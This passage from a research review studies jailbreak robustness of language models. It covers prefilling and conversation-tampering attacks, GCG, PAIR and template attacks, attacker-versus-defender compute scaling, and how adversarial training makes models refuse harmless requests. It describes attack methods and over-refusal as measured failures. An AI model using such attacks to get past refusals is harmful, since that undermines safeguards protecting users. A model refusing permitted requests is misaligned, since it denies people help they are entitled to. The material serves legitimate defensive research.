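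In the min-max objective, this rule removes every pair $(\tilde x,w)$ in which the response prefix $w$ is not empty. The server can enforce it exactly, so it guarantees protection against direct prefilling. It also puts a header between the adversary's text and the model's first token, which is where refusals are strongest. The model still has to handle the worst prompt $\tilde x$, and a prompt that gets the model to write a harmful opening itself produces the same kind of prefix. The rule does not protect open-weight models.

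Users can also alter the earlier turns of a conversation. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic added a check that detects changes to the instructions, tools or earlier messages. By default, a request that fails the check returns an error, but developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning and continue. The check applies only when the request includes the model's earlier reasoning, so it doesn't prevent all invented conversation history.

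Anthropic still measures how its models respond to prefilled text. Its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although most other alignment measures improved. When a model rejects prefills, outside researchers can no longer repeat the Sonnet 4 depth test through its ordinary interface, so mainly the developer can measure how its refusals change with depth.

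## Measurements of what robustness costs: model size, compute and over-refusal

Most of the training experiments on refusals used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they reveal little about the effect of model size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured that effect across three orders of magnitude in size, mainly on classifiers. Other work has measured how many harmless requests a model stops answering when it becomes harder to attack.

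### Robustness and model size

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models. The Pythia family has ten sizes, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens. As classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models in the study range from 0.5 to 14 billion. The team fine-tuned them on up to six tasks with two possible answers each:

- detecting spam
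- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- finding the longer of two words

The attacks on the classifiers were GCG, BEAST and random tokens, each of which appends a short suffix to the input. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly, so that lower accuracy alone didn't make a model look less robust.

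Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. In each round, the team attacked 200 more examples and trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds and examples to reach a given attack success rate, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. They kept any initial advantage over smaller models but did not increase it.

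Robustness on held-out examples kept improving with more rounds, so these tests showed no sign of robust overfitting. But the runs repeated examples too few times to rule it out. In the longest GCG runs, which had 60 rounds, an attacked example appeared about four times on average if each round made a single pass over its data. The image classifiers' robustness declined only after they had seen each example many more times.

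Larger models also handled a small change in the attack better. When the adversarial tokens appeared 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Larger models may therefore generalize a little further beyond the attack they were trained on, but they still overfit to it.

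### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues compare the attacker's and defender's compute by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations, and computing gradients takes another $4NT$. The defender's total covers both the training updates and the search for adversarial examples, while the attacker's total is for one input.

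They then plot the attack compute $A$ needed for a 2% success rate against the compute $D$ already spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales the points lie roughly on a line, which means that

$$A = c\,D^{\,b},$$

where $b$ is the slope and $c$ a constant. If $b=1$, doubling both budgets leaves the success rate unchanged. In these experiments $b$ was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their spending.

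Suppose $b=0.5$, the defender has used $10^{16}$ operations, and an attack needs $10^{14}$ to succeed 2% of the time. If the defender doubles its compute, the attack needs $\sqrt2\times10^{14}$ operations, or about 41% more. An attacker who has also doubled their compute has $2\times10^{14}$, enough to succeed more than 2% of the time. To make the attack need ten times as much compute, the defender would have to use 100 times as much.

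Defending can take less total compute than attacking even when the slope is below 1. In this example, the defence uses as much compute as attacks on 100 inputs, but the defender trains only once for all inputs. On spam, the defence took little compute at first. An attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used only ten times as much compute as one such attack.

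Increasing model size favoured the defender. A simple calculation helps explain why. If a model is ten times as large, each step takes both sides about ten times as much compute. If it also needs only half as many training rounds, the defender's total compute rises fivefold and the attacker's tenfold. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, attacking large enough models could eventually take more compute than defending them. But their estimate of the defender's compute leaves out pretraining the larger model and the extra compute needed to answer every ordinary user.

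### From classifiers to refusals

Spam detection is a reasonable stand-in for a safety filter that reads a prompt and returns one label, but a weaker one for a chatbot's refusals. A classifier makes one decision and writes no reply, so an attacker can't prefill the reply's opening and the model can't recover from a bad start. Even without an attack, the best models were right only about 70% of the time on the task closest in subject to refusals, which was choosing the more harmless conversation.

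The classifiers also trained on ordinary examples of both labels throughout, and their accuracy without an attack stayed the same or improved. In refusal training, the harmless examples often look nothing like the harmful ones, so a model can become robust by refusing anything that looks suspicious. The classifier experiments may therefore miss over-refusal, the main drawback of robust refusals.

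Howe and colleagues tested real refusals on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and the larger models were consistently more robust. They think this is probably because the models had already had safety training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to break three models from the same family on half of 200 harmful requests. The table gives the compute in trillions of operations. The template attack wraps each request in a ready-made disguise, such as a role-play or an encoding.

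| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

GCG took 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of this increase comes from running a model 14 times as large, and the number of search steps rose much less. Size gave little protection against PAIR and templates, each of which broke the largest model on at least 94% of requests within ten attempts.

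Training made a larger difference than size in some of these tests. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive training stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Harmless requests that robust models refuse

Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) made their strongest attacks succeed less often, but it also made models refuse more harmless questions. They measured these refusals with XSTest and general knowledge with MMLU.

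| Training | XSTest answered, Llama-3-8B | MMLU, Llama-3-8B | XSTest answered, Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| MixAT with GCG | 45.6% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

On Llama, DAT left MMLU scores almost unchanged, but the model answered 49 fewer of XSTest's 250 safe questions, a drop of about 20 percentage points. Testing only on MMLU would have missed this increase in over-refusal.

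The capacity argument calls for comparing models at equal over-refusal, which the Llama results also allow. The models trained with DAT and CAT answered the same share of XSTest prompts, but at least one attack succeeded for 36% of behaviours after DAT and 88% after CAT. DAT's extra robustness therefore came without extra over-refusal on this test. XSTest scores also changed little when Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16.

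Giving more weight to harmless data could also make DAT more helpful. But when its compliance was close to the original model's, DAT was only about as robust to generated prompts as the earlier methods, which gave little protection against such prompts.

The tradeoff was even sharper with WARDEN, which gives hard examples more weight. One version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of zero but answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless queries. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues made another version that differed only in how it weighted the examples. It answered all 40 queries, but attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time.

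The tradeoff varied by method. On Zephyr-7B, no attacks succeeded against MixAT with WARDEN, and it answered all 40 queries. CAPO with WARDEN had a 12.1% attack success rate and answered only 47.5% of the queries. A model of this size can evidently resist these four attacks and still answer simple requests. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a harder test, and answering all 40 queries is still compatible with a true refusal rate of about 7%.

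Recovery training can also cause over-refusal. In the tests of long harmful openings, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that models trained on recovery examples often refused harmless queries at double-digit rates, while the linear probe refused almost none. But Zhao and colleagues saw no increase in over-refusal on XSTest from recovery examples alone, so the effect probably depends on the rest of the training data.

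### One training run at several checkpoints

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2, the training method that uses GCG suffixes. They tested every checkpoint on the same set of GCG attacks and generated new GCG attacks against three of them. Three annotators judged the answers to 60 harmless prompts.

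| Training steps | Success of fixed attacks | Success of fresh attacks | XSTest refusals | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

After 50 steps, the model had reached the trivial solution to the min-max problem, refusing every XSTest question and giving no useful answers. As it became more helpful, attacks began to work again. For comparison, a model given 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning refused 7.6% of XSTest questions, and the fixed attacks succeeded against it 57.8% of the time.

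The rising attack success looks like robust overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that the model was moving away from constant refusal, which would make it easier to attack even on its training requests. Robust overfitting would raise attack success only on new requests, so measuring attack success on the training requests at the same checkpoints would separate the two explanations.

Lan and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts depended on closely related internal activity. At step 500, removing up to three directions from the activations in one layer cut the success of fixed attacks from 25% to zero but raised XSTest refusals from 22.8% to 96.8%. The number of directions involved in refusal hardly changed during training. These results are consistent with the model becoming more or less willing to refuse in general, without learning a finer distinction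 between harmful and harmless requests.

### Rewards that reduce the tradeoff

The best evidence against a fixed tradeoff comes from Kim and Kumar's *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). They trained SEAR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, to explore the harmful side of a request before giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, training rewards the reasoning tokens for harmful content, with that reward capped at 0.3, and separately rewards the answer tokens for safety. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for being helpful. The idea is that a model can better judge whether a request asks for something harmful once it has worked out what a harmful reading would involve.

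They compared SEAR with two models that started from the same weights and used the same data. One received a reward only for the safety of its answers to harmful prompts. The other received both rewards, but added together and applied to the whole reply. To score each model, Kim and Kumar combined its safety $s$ under GCG and PAIR with the share $c$ of borderline harmless prompts that it answered:

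$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+c^2}{2}}.$$

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the safety-only reward and 0.910 for the combined reward. TARS-7B, an earlier model nearly five times the size of SEAR, scored 0.909.

The differences look small on this scale because a model that refuses everything would score 0.71. If SEAR and the safety-only model were both perfectly safe, their scores would correspond to answering 85% and 77% of the harmless prompts. SEAR was also safer when an adversary prefilled its reasoning with harmful text. Its answers scored 0.901 for safety on the ClearHarm benchmark, compared with 0.869 for the safety-only model.

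An obvious drawback of SEAR is that its harmful reasoning may itself help an adversary who can read it, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read it. A company could hide the reasoning from users, but for open-weight models the threat set should include harm anywhere in the output. The reported scores cover only the final answer.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed the objective in another way. Their method has a model reply to an attacked prompt, while a frozen copy of the model is given the original request. When the reply is harmful, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's at every position. On two models, attacks succeeded less often after this training than after DAT, but some over-refusal remained.

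### Capacity, data or objective

Over-refusal could have at least three causes that developers might fix. The model may be too small to represent the border between harmful and harmless requests, the training data may contain too few examples near that border, or the training objective may reward overly broad refusals.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, come closest to separating the effect of model size from that of training data. They sampled 64 replies to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, produced a harmful reply. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on safe replies to either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. Some runs also included an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

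| Model and training | Attack success | Refusals of look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
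| 3B, hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half and look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Adding look-alikes to the training data made attacks more successful, but it reduced over-refusal enough to improve the tradeoff between the two. The baseline for this comparison sends each prompt at random either to the original 8B model or to the one trained on the hardest half alone. Sending 68% of prompts to the trained model would give an attack success rate of 5.1%, and the pair would refuse 64% of look-alikes. The model trained with look-alikes refused 49% at the same attack success rate. Each of the four models trained with look-alikes had an advantage of about 15 points over this kind of baseline.

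Model size also seems to matter. With random attacks and look-alikes, the two models had similar attack success rates, 7.9% and 6.8%, but the smaller one refused 22 percentage points more of the look-alikes and slightly fewer of the plain harmless prompts. The argument about the border predicted this pattern for a model that lacks capacity. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than size. Gupta and colleagues also mined each model's training prompts separately and tested on fixed prompts instead of searching for new attacks.

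Other studies also suggest that training data affects over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts suspicious-looking phrases from harmful training requests and writes harmless examples around them. Training on 248 of these examples reduced over-refusal more than training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions did. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that adding harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers compared with training on refusals alone. Since both improved, training on refusals alone had not reached the limit of the tradeoff between them.

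Over-refusal also depends on the wording of the example answers. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B on helpful answers the model had written itself, in place of answers from an outside dataset. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version of the training and from 25.2% to 4.4% in the other, while unsafe answers increased modestly.

Given these results, data and objective are more likely than capacity to be the main causes of the tradeoff in models with 7 billion parameters or more. SEAR improved the tradeoff without changing the model's size or the training prompts, and the linear probe results were also evidence against capacity as the main cause. Capacity could still be a limit for smaller models, or against stronger attacks than these studies used.

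To separate the three causes, an experiment would need to vary them together. Researchers could take five model sizes from one family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and train each with 0, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 distinct harmless examples that resemble harmful requests. They would train every combination once with ordinary adversarial training and once with separate rewards for reasoning and answers, keeping the number of updates constant. In each case, they would adjust the weight on harmless data until new attacks succeeded 5% of the time before measuring over-refusal.

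The most informative measurement would be over-refusal on the border examples used in training. If small models refuse these examples and larger ones don't, capacity is probably the limit. If a model answers them but refuses new border examples, and training on more examples eliminates those refusals, the limit is data. If over-refusal changes with the training objective while model size and data stay fixed, the objective is at least part of the cause.

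Some over-refusal may remain after all these changes. The test set should therefore separate requests that are harmless as written from those that are harmless only if the user's claims are true, such as the nurse's question about a lethal dose. If the model still refuses the second kind at every size, with every amount of data and under both objectives, it probably lacks the information to do better.
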